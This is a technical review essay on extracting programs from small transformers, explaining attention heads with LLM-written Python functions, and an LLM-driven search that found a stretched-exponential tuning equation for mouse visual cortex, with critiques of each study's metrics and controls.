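Two studies from early 2026 extract programs from transformers. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) changes the network so that its computations are easier to separate. In its Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate named numbers, and each layer appends new numbers instead of adding its output to the existing ones. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small block of neurons reads two numbers and outputs one. Early in training, each head or block reads a weighted mixture of possible inputs, which gradually narrows to specific ones.

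Zhang and colleagues check whether each attention head always copies from a fixed distance back or always picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. They use symbolic regression to find a formula with two inputs for each block of neurons. They then substitute these pieces into one another, working backwards from the output.

For the parity of the last two bits, for example, the raw program has constants like 3.57 and −0.61. Multiplying it out gives

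```
0.99·x + 0.99·p − 2.00·x·p + 0.01
```

where x is the current bit and p the previous one. Zhang and colleagues report this as x + p − 2xp, which is exactly the parity. The neat formula thus includes a judgement that 0.99 should be 1, although some of the difference comes from the constants being printed to two decimal places.

The extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, many of them from the MIPS benchmark. They reached 0.99 on binary addition, which MIPS solves exactly, and 0.98 on checking whether brackets balance. They reached only 0.02 on simulating motion in a magnetic field.

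Unlike MIPS, the method can also handle continuous quantities. On five such tasks, including a moving average and a damped oscillator, the programs' typical error ranged from 0.0000004 to 0.009. The programs are close approximations, and their errors are not guaranteed to stay small on inputs outside the tested range.

Because Zhang and colleagues design the network, they can influence which program comes out. When they removed the neuron blocks from a network that finds the larger of two numbers, it switched from arithmetic to an attention head that copies the larger one. This influence helps them find alternative algorithms, but it also makes the programs weak evidence of what an ordinary transformer would learn. The networks are small, and Zhang and colleagues warn that tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

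### Ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) started with ordinary small GPT-2-style transformers. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One operation selects earlier positions, another averages a variable over them, and a third transforms each position separately.

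They prove that such a transformer can be translated exactly into their version of RASP if a linear operation can replace its layer normalisation, which rescales activations. The exact program soon becomes too long to be useful to a reader, because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most common character in a string, the program has 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model.

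Huang and colleagues then remove every part whose removal barely changes the model's predictions and replace the remaining matrices with simple standard ones where possible. Both programs shrink to three lines. They compute the fraction of the string that each character has accounted for and give the highest score to the most frequent. The task is much like the one on which MIPS failed because the networks kept a continuous quantity, but it is easy here because variables in this version of RASP can hold any real number.

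The short programs no longer match the network exactly. Huang and colleagues accept a program if it makes the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150:

| | Tasks where the model also works on longer inputs | Of these, programs extracted | Tasks where it doesn't | Of these, programs extracted |
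|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

They argue that a model that fails on longer inputs probably doesn't implement a short program, so there is none to extract. This is plausible, but a failed extraction is not enough evidence for it, because the method also failed on five languages where the model did work on longer inputs. For brackets nested up to a fixed depth, the method succeeded at depths 2, 4 and 12 but failed at depth 3, where it could not replace the layer normalisation.

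Line counts also understate the programs' complexity. The bracket program for depth 4 has three lines, not counting the final output step, but they include a function that the pipeline could not reduce to a standard one. Huang and colleagues worked out what it does by plotting its outputs for sample inputs, so the complete explanation includes a plot as well as the program. The function compares the fractions of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker, which occurs exactly once. After three opening brackets and one closing bracket, these fractions are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Another opening bracket is allowed because 3/5 − 1/5 is less than 4 × 1/5.

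Huang and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, because its training data are too varied. They think individual skills within the model might be reducible, since language models contain attention heads that copy repeated text much as one of the programs they extracted does. They have not tested this, and their method doesn't yet cover the position encodings that most current language models use.

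## Attention heads imitated by Python functions

The programs in the previous section explain small networks, but a more modest aim for a full-size language model is to explain one component at a time and accept an approximate match. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (June 2026), Hayes, Li and Andreas had a language model write a Python function for every attention head in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. They then ran all of these except BERT, an older design that reads text in both directions, with functions supplying the attention weights.

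### What a head computes

At each token, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it. The head computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. To score an earlier token, it multiplies the current token's query by the earlier token's key, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For scores of 2, 0.75 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.12 and 1, so the weights are about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The head adds up the three values in these proportions and passes the result to the residual stream.

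For a text of n tokens, a head's weights form an n-by-n table called the attention matrix, with one row for each token. Every row sums to 1. In GPT-2 and the two Llama models, the entries for later tokens are zero because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

The Python functions imitate only this table. The values still come from the network, so the function determines only where a "replaced" head copies from, not what it copies from there. The function also works from the raw text, while the head works from the residual stream, so a good match doesn't explain how the head finds the right token. Anthropic researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread describe the lack of such an explanation as a serious gap in their own diagrams of model computations, since for many prompts the main thing to explain is why a head attended where it did. Programs extracted from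 a network's weights can provide this explanation. For example, the sorting program that Huang and colleagues extracted contains the head's selection rule, which favours the smallest numbers larger than the current one.

### From attention weights to code

Hayes, Li and Andreas recorded attention matrices on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, because simple text makes a head's behaviour easier to isolate. They kept the largest 2.5% of the weights and listed them as pairs of tokens in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. In a sample from the prompt for one GPT-2 head, nearly every token attends to itself. For example, the full stop's weight on itself is 0.968, and its weight on an earlier exclamation mark is 0.022.

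The prompt specifies a function that takes a sentence and returns a matrix whose rows sum to 1. It also gives examples of patterns to look for, such as attention to the first token, to the previous token, or to the head of a phrase. The function may use spaCy and NLTK, two Python libraries for analysing language.

Candidates that don't run get a score of zero. The pipeline compares the others with the real attention matrices and takes the best one. For the sentences on which this candidate does best and worst, it shows the language model the real and predicted patterns side by side so that the model can write a corrected version. There is only one round of correction. The pipeline then chooses between the original and the correction based on their scores on sentences that the language model has not seen.

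This process used fewer than 4,000 candidates, all from Claude Sonnet 4, and cost about $150. It produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models, at about nine cents each. By Paulo and colleagues' estimate, a one-line label for an autoencoder feature costs about a fiftieth of a cent. (The time people need to check the programs is a separate cost.)

### Intersection-over-union

The score that ranks the candidates is intersection-over-union, or IoU. For each entry, one takes the smaller of the real and predicted weights, and then the larger. IoU is the sum of the smaller ones divided by the sum of the larger ones:

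```
IoU = Σ min(real, predicted) / Σ max(real, predicted)
```

Suppose the real row is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a program predicts (1, 0, 0). The smaller values are 0.7, 0 and 0, which sum to 0.7. The larger ones are 1, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 1.3. The IoU is 0.7 / 1.3, or 0.54, even though the program picked the right token. Here are some other predictions for the same row:

| Predicted row | Sum of smaller values | IoU |
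|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Both rows sum to 1, so the two sums in the IoU always add up to 2. If S is the share of the weight that the program places correctly, the IoU is S / (2 − S). An IoU of 0.69 means that about 82% of the weight is in the right place, and an IoU of 0.28 means about 44%. In the table, equal weights score nearly as well as putting all the weight on the right token, so a middling IoU doesn't show what kind of mistake a program makes.

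### Which program fits which head

Hayes, Li and Andreas report two scores for each head, one for the program written for it and one for the best program in the whole library. The best programs have a mean IoU of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B. They clearly beat uniform attention and two kinds of random attention in every model. The programs fit BERT's heads worst, and in one example the program adds a diagonal stripe of attention that the real head lacks.

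The study's figures don't all agree. The abstract gives a median IoU "as high as 70%" and fewer than 1,000 programs. If the median for Llama-3B is at most 70%, a mean of 79% requires the better half of its heads to average at least 88%, which is hard to square with the statement that a substantial fraction of heads score below 60%. The number of programs may be easier to explain, since several heads can share a best program and the library may contain fewer than 1,000 that are the best for any head. An appendix gives lower means for the two smaller models:

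| | GPT-2 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 704 |
| Mean IoU of best program, main text | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Mean IoU of best program, appendix | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Mean IoU of the program written for the head | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Heads whose own program was not the best | 95.8% | 99.9% |

According to the main text, choosing the best program raises the mean by 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.39 in TinyLlama. These gains match the means in the appendix, so the lower figures are probably safer.

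Most surprisingly, the program written for a head was its best match for 6 heads in GPT-2 and 1 in TinyLlama (last row of the table). Picking the best match at random from the model's own programs would give about 1 such head in each model. Near-duplicates in the library could account for some of these low counts, because a copy that scores slightly higher would take first place, but they can't explain a gain of 0.39. On average, the programs that Claude wrote after seeing a TinyLlama head's weights placed less than half of the weight correctly.

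The language model therefore mainly supplies varied guesses, and the search through the library does the matching. The program matched to a head may not be a conclusion that the explainer drew from evidence about that head. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a program that fits many heads may describe a common type. But matching from a library affects the comparison between models. Hayes, Li and Andreas suggest that larger models score higher because each of their heads has a narrower function. A simpler reason is that TinyLlama's heads are matched against 704 programs and GPT-2's against 144, and the best match from a larger pool tends to score higher. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3B has slightly fewer heads than TinyLlama and still scores higher.

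Many of the best matches explain little about what the head is for. A substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads fit programs that attend mainly to the first token, and such programs dominate the early layers. Since each row of attention weights must sum to 1, a head with nothing useful to read must still put its weight somewhere, often on the first token. Researchers call this an attention sink. If a head puts all its weight on the first token in nine rows out of ten and attends only to other tokens in the tenth, the program "always attend to the first token" gets an IoU of 0.82 but misses the only interesting row. The study acknowledges that some heads in Llama-3B behave this way.

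### Replacing heads and removing them

Hayes, Li and Andreas also tested the programs with a form of activation patching. They replaced the real attention weights in the running models with the output of the best programs, starting with the heads whose programs fit best. They then measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely choices. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity on TinyStories by as little as 16% on average.

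Hayes, Li and Andreas compared this with two alternatives. In the first, they gave each head a program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5 to 10% of heads had been replaced. With a quarter replaced, Llama-3B answered 48% of questions correctly on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, which is no better than guessing. Wrong attention patterns are clearly harmful, though the control is imperfect because the categories overlap more than the researchers had intended.

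The second alternative, removal, is more informative. Hayes, Li and Andreas set each head's output to zero, in the same order as before. If the model does equally well without a head, its success with a program in that head's place doesn't show that the program imitates the head well. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, programs did less damage than removal at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or removed. The researchers think that the heads replaced first are mostly attention sinks, which the model hardly needs.

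They also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. Replacing 30 to 40% of the heads did not significantly reduce accuracy, and they conclude from this that the programs almost completely capture the role of up to 30 to 40% of all heads. The removal results don't support such a strong conclusion. On these questions, GPT-2 did about as well with heads removed as with heads replaced until roughly half were gone, and TinyLlama until about a third. Llama-3B is the only model in which the programs have a visible advantage over removal when 30 to 40% of the heads are replaced. The tests could also miss a small loss of accuracy, because each used 200 questions, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

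Some models did slightly better with a few heads replaced. Hayes, Li and Andreas suspect the gain comes from removing heads rather than from the programs. This is plausible because some heads hurt performance. *Causal Head Gating* introduced a method that sorts the heads of Llama 3 models into facilitating, interfering and irrelevant ones by their effect on a task. Replacing an interfering head with a poor imitation could well improve the score.

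The damage from removing attention heads also depends heavily on which heads are removed. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that a learned selection method could prune heads while preserving or improving perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Pruning the same number of heads at random from GPT-2-XL raised perplexity from 10.08 to 146.82. A figure like "25% replaced" therefore means little without knowing which heads were replaced.

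### Patterns that ignore the text

A fixed attention pattern is a harder baseline for a program to beat than removing the head. Many heads attend in much the same way whatever the text says, and for these a fixed pattern would do as well as a program that analyses the sentence. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, tested such patterns to reduce the computation needed for training. They trained a model with 144 heads, the same number as GPT-2 small, and halfway through training chose the 36 heads whose attention varied least between texts. They replaced each of these heads' attention weights with the head's average pattern and continued training. The final perplexity was 0.77% higher than with ordinary attention.

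This can't be compared directly with the 16% above, because here the rest of the network had half of its training left to adapt. When Li and colleagues instead replaced randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer, the penalty nearly doubled. They also tried patterns with random preferences for particular positions and distances. The differences between these and the fitted patterns were small at replacement rates of up to 25% and widened at higher rates. So in a model that can adapt, replacing a quarter of the heads is a weak test of whether a pattern is accurate.

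Li and colleagues also found that using fixed patterns did better than removing the same heads, given the same amount of training text. But a pruning method that chose which heads to remove by how sensitive the model's loss was to each did better than the fixed patterns. So the heads that are easiest to imitate are not necessarily the easiest to remove.

Hayes, Li and Andreas compared their programs with uniform attention when measuring IoU, but in the running models they compared them only with wrong programs and with removing the head. A useful additional control would be to give each head its own average attention pattern. A program that beats this control must have captured something about how the head responds to the text.

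### Whether the programs capture gradual changes

A Python function can return weights like 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the prompt shows the explainer weights to three decimal places, but in practice a program may capture only which token receives the most attention. The IoU scores aren't enough to tell whether this happens. If a head puts 82% of its weight on one token in every row, a program that gives that token a weight of 1 will score about 0.69, the mean that the main text reports for GPT-2.

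This matters most when a weight depends on a continuous quantity, as in the line-break heads that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Take an invented head of this kind whose weight on the last line break rises steadily from 0 at the start of the line to 1 at the end, while the rest stays on the current token. Three programs for it would score as follows:

| Program | IoU |
|---|---|
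| Always attend to the line break | 0.33 |
| Attend to the current token in the first half of the line and to the line break in the second | 0.60 |
| Increase the weight on the line break in proportion to position | 1.00 |

The second program scores close to the appendix's mean for GPT-2, but it treats position as a yes/no variable. Haiku combines several such heads to determine how many characters remain. If each head had a sharp cut-off instead, their combined output would change at only a few distances, and all the distances between two changes would produce the same output.

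The filter in the prompt keeps only the largest 2.5% of the weights, which makes gradual changes harder to find. A head whose weight on some token falls slowly from 0.3 to 0.05 may hardly appear in the summary. This is consistent with the study's comment that, for Llama-3B, the library seems to identify the right family of behaviour for most heads but lacks the resolution to capture the specific variants.

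A simple test of whether the graded weights in each program's output matter would be to move all the weight in every row onto the largest entry and compute the IoU again. If the score barely changes, the graded weights contribute little to it. Hayes, Li and Andreas don't report a test like this.

Earlier work avoided the problem by using networks without graded attention. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), researchers trained small transformers under constraints that let them convert the result into Python. Each head is a function that returns 0 or 1 for a pair of tokens, so the program matches the network.

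Li and colleagues' fixed patterns, on the other hand, are graded by design. To save memory, they describe each pattern with a formula:

```
P(i, j) = exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j)) / Z(i)
```

P(i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j. α(j) is a preference for position j, ρ(i − j) is a preference for tokens i − j positions back, and Z(i) normalizes the row so that it sums to 1. Suppose that α is 2 for the first token, ρ is 0.75 for the previous token, and all other values are 0. The third token then has weights of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, as in the earlier example. The fourth token gives the first token a weight of 0.64, but the fiftieth gives it only 0.13 because many more tokens share the row. The label "attends to the first token" is therefore reasonable at the start of the text but poor by the fiftieth token.

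Each head needs one value of α for every position and one value of ρ for every distance, which makes 8,192 numbers for texts of 4,096 tokens. These are easier to read as two curves, where a reader would immediately see a spike at the first position or a slow decline with distance. The formula can't describe the line-break heads because it ignores the words, and the number of characters since the last line break depends on the lengths of the tokens. A Python function that counts the characters and then applies a fitted curve could describe these heads.

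### How readable the code is

An earlier stage of the project gives a sense of what the programs look like. Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, a project page from 2025, show three short examples. They predate the final library. The core of the first is:

```python
for i in range(1, len_seq - 1):
    out[i, i + 1] = 1
```

Here `out` is the attention matrix, and the two lines give each token a weight of 1 on the next token. Anyone who knows a little Python can read them in a few seconds and predict the matrix for a new sentence by hand. Two more lines make the first and last tokens attend to the first token, which is puzzling unless the reader knows that some models add a marker at each end of the text. The program is for a model like BERT, since tokens in GPT-2 can't attend to the next token.

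The second example is about as short but much harder to use. It links grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject, using spaCy to find the relations. A reader can understand the idea but can't predict the output without knowing how spaCy parses the sentence, and its parser is itself a trained model. The code also assumes that spaCy and the language model split the text in the same way. If the language model splits a word into two tokens, every later weight ends up one position off. The comment at the top of the program describes the intention but doesn't mention this problem. The later pipeline supplies functions for aligning the two sets of tokens.

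In all three examples, each token is either selected or not. The first uses ones and zeros, while the other two divide the weight equally among the tokens they select, apart from a tiny constant in the third. The page also has a function that combines several such programs with fitted coefficients. For example, 0.7 times "first token" plus 0.2 times "previous token" plus 0.1 times "current token" would reproduce the row (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) exactly. This could be a good compromise, since each program stays readable and its coefficient shows how much it matters. Describing the line-break head would still require coefficients that change with position or content.

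One-line labels for attention can be as ambiguous as those for neurons. Neuronpedia's *oai_attention-head* page shows labels that GPT-4o wrote using a prompt from OpenAI. One label, 'attends to the token "iPhone" from the token "Android"', leaves unclear whether the rule concerns phones, brand names or any two things being compared.

A readable and accurate program may still suggest the wrong role for an attention head. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied small models trained on brackets and found two kinds of attention pattern that seemed to implement the rule for nesting. Models with either kind were more likely to follow the rule on unfamiliar inputs. Forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens damaged the models with one kind of pattern, which detects violations of the rule, but improved the models with the other. The second pattern was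 suppressing the rule it seemed to implement, so a program that imitated it perfectly would have misled anyone who inferred its purpose from the code.

The choice of text may also matter. A May 2026 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, which introduces the head-inspection tool HeadVis, notes that a head's behaviour can look quite different on a broad range of text than on a particular dataset. Hayes, Li and Andreas wrote and scored their programs only on TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories, and the question-answering tests measure the model's answers rather than how closely the programs' attention weights match the heads'. Recomputing the IoU of the 1,664 programs on source code or legal text would take little compute and would show which programs still match their heads on other kinds of text.

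## A tuning-curve equation for visual cortex found by a language model

Hayes, Li and Andreas looked for a separate program for each attention head and allowed one round of correction. Kenneth Harris's group at University College London instead had a language model revise its programs over a few hundred attempts to find one equation that would fit many neurons in mouse visual cortex. Their November 2025 preprint, *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery*, reports that the resulting equation also reproduced a property of the whole population that the search had not targeted.

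### Cells that predict the wrong population

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons respond most strongly to stripes at a particular angle. To measure a neuron's tuning curve, which is its response as a function of angle, researchers show a mouse striped patterns called gratings at many angles. The standard equation for the curve is a Gaussian, or bell curve. For gratings that drift across the screen, researchers usually add two Gaussians half a turn apart, because a neuron that prefers stripes moving one way often also responds to the same stripes moving the opposite way.

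The angle is a single quantity that repeats, so the population's responses should trace a loop. Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex*, using a method that detects holes and loops in data. A loop can be nearly flat or bend through many dimensions. One way to tell which is to look at the spectrum, which lists the variance along each principal component from largest to smallest.

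Gaussian tuning curves predict a spectrum that falls exponentially. The recorded spectrum instead follows a power law, with the variance of the nth component proportional to 1/n⁴, according to the group's later conference poster, *AI-discovered tuning equations explain high-dimensional population codes*. From the 10th component to the 100th, a 1/n⁴ spectrum falls by a factor of 10,000, while an exponential spectrum that halved at every component would fall by a factor of about 10²⁷. When neuroscientists call the population code high-dimensional, they mean that its spectrum falls slowly.

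Harris and his colleagues had already found a power law in V1's responses to visual stimuli, and Quanta Magazine's *A Power Law Keeps the Brain's Perceptions Balanced* (2019) reported that its significance had stumped them. Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues raise a broader problem, that high-dimensional recordings seem to conflict with the hypothesis that the brain computes with a few underlying variables.

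### The search loop

The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI*, an essay by the laboratory that ran the search, describes the procedure. The language model wrote Python programs that take a stimulus and a cell's constants, such as its preferred angle, and return a predicted response. A fixed piece of code scored each program by how well its equation fitted the recorded tuning curves, and the model's only task was to write a program with a better score.

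Each new prompt contained the source code and scores of earlier attempts, along with plots of where they differed from the real tuning curves, which the model could read as images. Programs that scored well appeared in later prompts so that new programs could build on them, as in artificial evolution. The search ran for 45 minutes, evaluated a few hundred equations and cost $8.25 in language-model fees, not counting the cost of the recordings or the researchers' time.

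Similar loops existed before this study. In *LLM-SR* (2024), a language model writes the structure of an equation as a program and an optimiser then fits the constants, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic. Programs can also contain rules such as "if the temperature is above this value", which are awkward to express in ordinary symbolic regression. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a method in which a model is shown a graph, proposes an equation and then evolves its proposals. The V1 search combined program-writing with plots, and it looked for one structure that would fit many cells, each with its own constants.

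Because the score is fixed, a false claim about an equation cannot raise that equation's score, but the winner may still be hard to read. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a similar search on five datasets of learning behaviour. The best programs fit as well as neural networks but were long, redundant and hard to interpret. The researchers therefore kept a range of programs that traded accuracy against simplicity, and the simplest ones helped explain how the learning was organised. In the V1 search, a short equation also scored well, whether through luck or good design.

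### An exponent in place of 2

The new equation adds a few features to the Gaussian. The most important one replaces the exponent 2 with a constant p that can differ from cell to cell. For a curve with a single peak, and ignoring the fact that angles wrap around, one could write it like this:

```python
from math import exp

def response(angle, preferred, width, height, baseline, p):
    x = abs(angle - preferred) / width
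    return baseline + height * exp(-x ** p)
```

When p = 2, this is a Gaussian. The next table gives exp(−|x|^p), where x is the distance from the preferred angle in units of the width.

| x | p = 2 | p = 1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

A smaller p makes the response drop faster just beside the peak and more slowly far from it. At p = 1, the two sides meet at a corner. Below 1, they become vertical at the top and form a spike. Between 1 and 2, the peak looks round, but its curvature at the very top is infinite. The essay's association of spiky peaks with exponents below 1 is therefore consistent with the poster's limit of 2 for a power-law spectrum.

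According to the poster, the fitted values of p in V1 cluster near 1. The function is old and widely used in other sciences, where it is called the "stretched exponential". The essay says the group later wondered why none of them had thought of it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that models' familiarity with known formulas makes benchmarks for equation discovery harder to interpret. That familiarity helped here, because the task was to find a suitable equation rather than invent one.

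According to the essay, the improvement in single-cell fits was modest and came only from stimuli close to the peak. Each equation has its own width, height and baseline for every cell, and adjusting these probably removes much of the Gaussian's error in the flanks, where the table might suggest a larger difference. But the Gaussian has no constant that sharpens the peak without narrowing the whole curve.

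### From a pointed peak to a power law

If all the cells share one shape of tuning curve and their preferred angles are evenly spaced, the population's spectrum follows from the Fourier analysis of one cell, which links the spectrum to the exponent. The principal components are then waves, as with character counts, but because angles repeat, each wave fits a whole number of cycles into the range and comes as a sine and a cosine. The variance of each component is proportional to the square of that wave's strength in a single tuning curve.

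A wave with k cycles is sensitive to details about 1/k wide. Close to the peak, exp(−|x|^p) is approximately 1 − |x|^p, so over a distance of 1/k the curve falls by about 1/k^p. The fall extends over a stretch about 1/k long, and multiplying the two gives a wave strength of about 1/k^(p+1). Squaring this gives the variance:

```
variance of the wave with k cycles  ∝  1 / k^(2(p + 1))
```

For p = 1 the exponent is 4, which matches the recordings. For p = 0.5 it is 3. Two components share each number of cycles, so component n has about n/2 cycles, and the exponent is the same for n as for the number of cycles.

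This estimate gives the wrong exponent, 6, for the Gaussian because it omits a factor of sin(πp/2), which is 1 at p = 1 and 0 at p = 2. Near its peak the Gaussian is approximately 1 − x², which has derivatives of every order, so the contributions from the peak cancel and leave only a rapidly vanishing remainder. The same happens for any curve that is smooth everywhere. The preprint's theorem is the general result that a population can encode a low-dimensional stimulus in a high-dimensional way only if its tuning curves are not smooth.

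The table illustrates the size of the effect for an invented population in which the preferred angles cover 180° evenly and every cell has a width of 20°. It gives the variance of each wave relative to the wave with one cycle.

| Cycles in 180° | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.00000000003 | 0.0009 |
| 20 | less than 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.00006 |

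With p = 1, going from 10 to 20 cycles divides the variance by about 15.5, close to the 16 that the power law predicts. With p = 2, there is effectively no variance beyond the first few waves.

The usual way of counting dimensions misses this difference. In both populations, six components explain 95% of the variance, the threshold that De and Chaudhuri use. The populations differ only at stricter thresholds. To explain 99.9%, the Gaussian population needs about 9 components and the pointed one about 25. "High-dimensional" in this study therefore means that the activity has a long tail of small components, not that it takes many components to explain most of the activity.

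No recording can show that a peak is exactly pointed. If V1's peaks were rounded over the last half-degree, the spectrum would follow the power law at wavelengths much longer than half a degree and then drop quickly. The data can support only the claim that the peaks stay sharp down to the finest detail the experiment resolved, which is enough to explain the spectrum over the measured range.

### How much the population match proves

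The researchers scored equations only on single cells, and the best-scoring equation also predicted the population's spectrum, including its exponent. The search didn't use the spectrum, so the match can't be a result of selecting equations that reproduced it.

The match is not entirely separate evidence, though. Kriegeskorte and Wei's argument about tuning and geometry implies that the average tuning curves of all the cells determine the shape of the population's average activity, so an equation that fitted every tuning curve perfectly would have to reproduce the spectrum. But the match does test whether the equation captures a kind of detail that has little effect on the single-cell score. In the invented population with p = 1, the first ten components hold almost 99% of the variance, so an equation could get everything after them wrong and lose about one percentage point. The Gaussian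 makes this kind of mistake, which may be why it stayed in use for so long.

The exponent also depends on how p varies among cells. In a mixed population, the cells with the smallest p dominate the far end of the spectrum, because their waves weaken most slowly. A minority of cells with p = 0.5 would gradually lower the exponent from 4 towards 3. An average p of about 1 is therefore not quite enough to predict an exponent of 4 at every component, and the prediction requires the whole distribution of fitted values.

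Head-direction cells, which are most active when an animal's head points in a particular direction, provide a better test of the idea because they are in a different part of the brain. The preprint reports that their tuning curves also have non-smooth peaks, which lead to a high-dimensional population code. According to the poster, the new equation consistently outperformed all the classical ones in V1 and in head-direction cells from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. This makes it less likely that the pointed peaks come from something peculiar to gratings or to the V1 recordings.

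The group also used the equation to study what a high-dimensional code is useful for. In simulated tasks that required telling apart very similar angles, a linear readout, which adds up the cells' responses with fixed weights, succeeded with the new tuning curves. It failed with smooth ones, even when the weights could be arbitrarily large. The reason may be that an output can change sharply with angle only if the readout uses the fast waves. In the invented population with p = 1, the readout must amplify the 20-cycle wave about 130 times as much as the one-cycle wave. With p = 2, it must amplify it about 10²¹ times as much, and any noise in the cells would swamp the signal.

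Researchers have long worried that a code with too much fine detail becomes oversensitive to tiny changes in the stimulus. For a single repeating quantity such as an angle, the population's loop becomes jagged at all scales, or fractal, when the exponent of the spectrum is 3 or below, which corresponds to p = 0.5 or less. V1's exponent of 4 is above this threshold, even though the tuning curves of individual cells have corners. Oversensitivity may also be less of a problem than researchers thought, since Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, prove that population codes remain robust even in highly sensitive regimes.

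The circuit mechanism behind such peaks is less certain. The poster shows that a stabilized supralinear network can turn smooth inputs into non-smooth outputs. In this standard model, a cell's output grows faster than its input while inhibition keeps the activity in check. The mechanism is therefore plausible, but this result doesn't show that the cortex uses it.

### What the researchers contributed

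The laboratory reports that people chose the question, the scoring function and the data, and recognised why the result mattered. They also proved the theorem and built the models of fine discrimination and of the circuit. The language model contributed steadily improving equations. The essay describes it as a collaborator who is not outstandingly creative but works without a break and knows about every field.

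The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that AI models can predict but have not learned to explain, and that people still have to compress large datasets into something they can remember and teach. The V1 search is at least a partial counterexample, because the program loop did the compressing. People still had to see that the exponent explained the spectrum, but nobody had asked the model to explain the spectrum, so we can't tell from the study whether it could have made that connection.

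Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, criticise how such searches choose models. They cite the V1 work as one application of search loops that rely on hand-made procedures and general-purpose scores. They argue that these loops leave unspecified the distribution over models they sample from, which makes their failures hard to understand. Their method keeps a population of candidate programs and weights each one by how probable it makes the data. It averages over the values of the programs' constants instead of choosing the best ones.

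This would be reasonable to try on tuning curves. Many equations with a pointed peak would probably fit single cells about as well as the stretched exponential, and a weighted set of them would show which properties are needed to fit the data. The theorem is partly protected against this ambiguity because it depends only on the shape close to the peak. Any bump with a corner at the top, even a triangle, has a spectrum that falls as 1/n⁴, so the main conclusion would still hold if another equation with a corner fit slightly better.

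In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) ran a language-model search on a simulated zebrafish whose wiring they knew. The search found models that predicted the activity much better than established methods did, but those models relied on statistical shortcuts instead of recovering the true system. The V1 equation only describes how responses depend on the angle, without specifying which connections produce them. Accurate predictions wouldn't be enough to show that it also captures the mechanism.

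### Whether a label or a plot would have been enough

A V1 cell is usually labeled with something like "responds to stripes at 45°", which gives the preferred angle but not the shape of the curve. A more careful label might be "sharply tuned to 45°", but neuroscientists would take "sharply" to mean "narrowly". A narrow Gaussian needs more components than a wide one, yet its spectrum still falls exponentially. A label could convey the theorem only if it described the two sides of the curve as meeting at a corner. That is a mathematical statement in words, and someone would think to write it only if they already knew that corners matter.

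A two-dimensional projection would have been misleading. In the invented example, the first two components form a perfect circle whether p is 1 or 2. They hold 72% of the variance for the pointed population and 61% for the Gaussian one, so the projection looks more complete for the pointed population, even though its code has the higher dimension.

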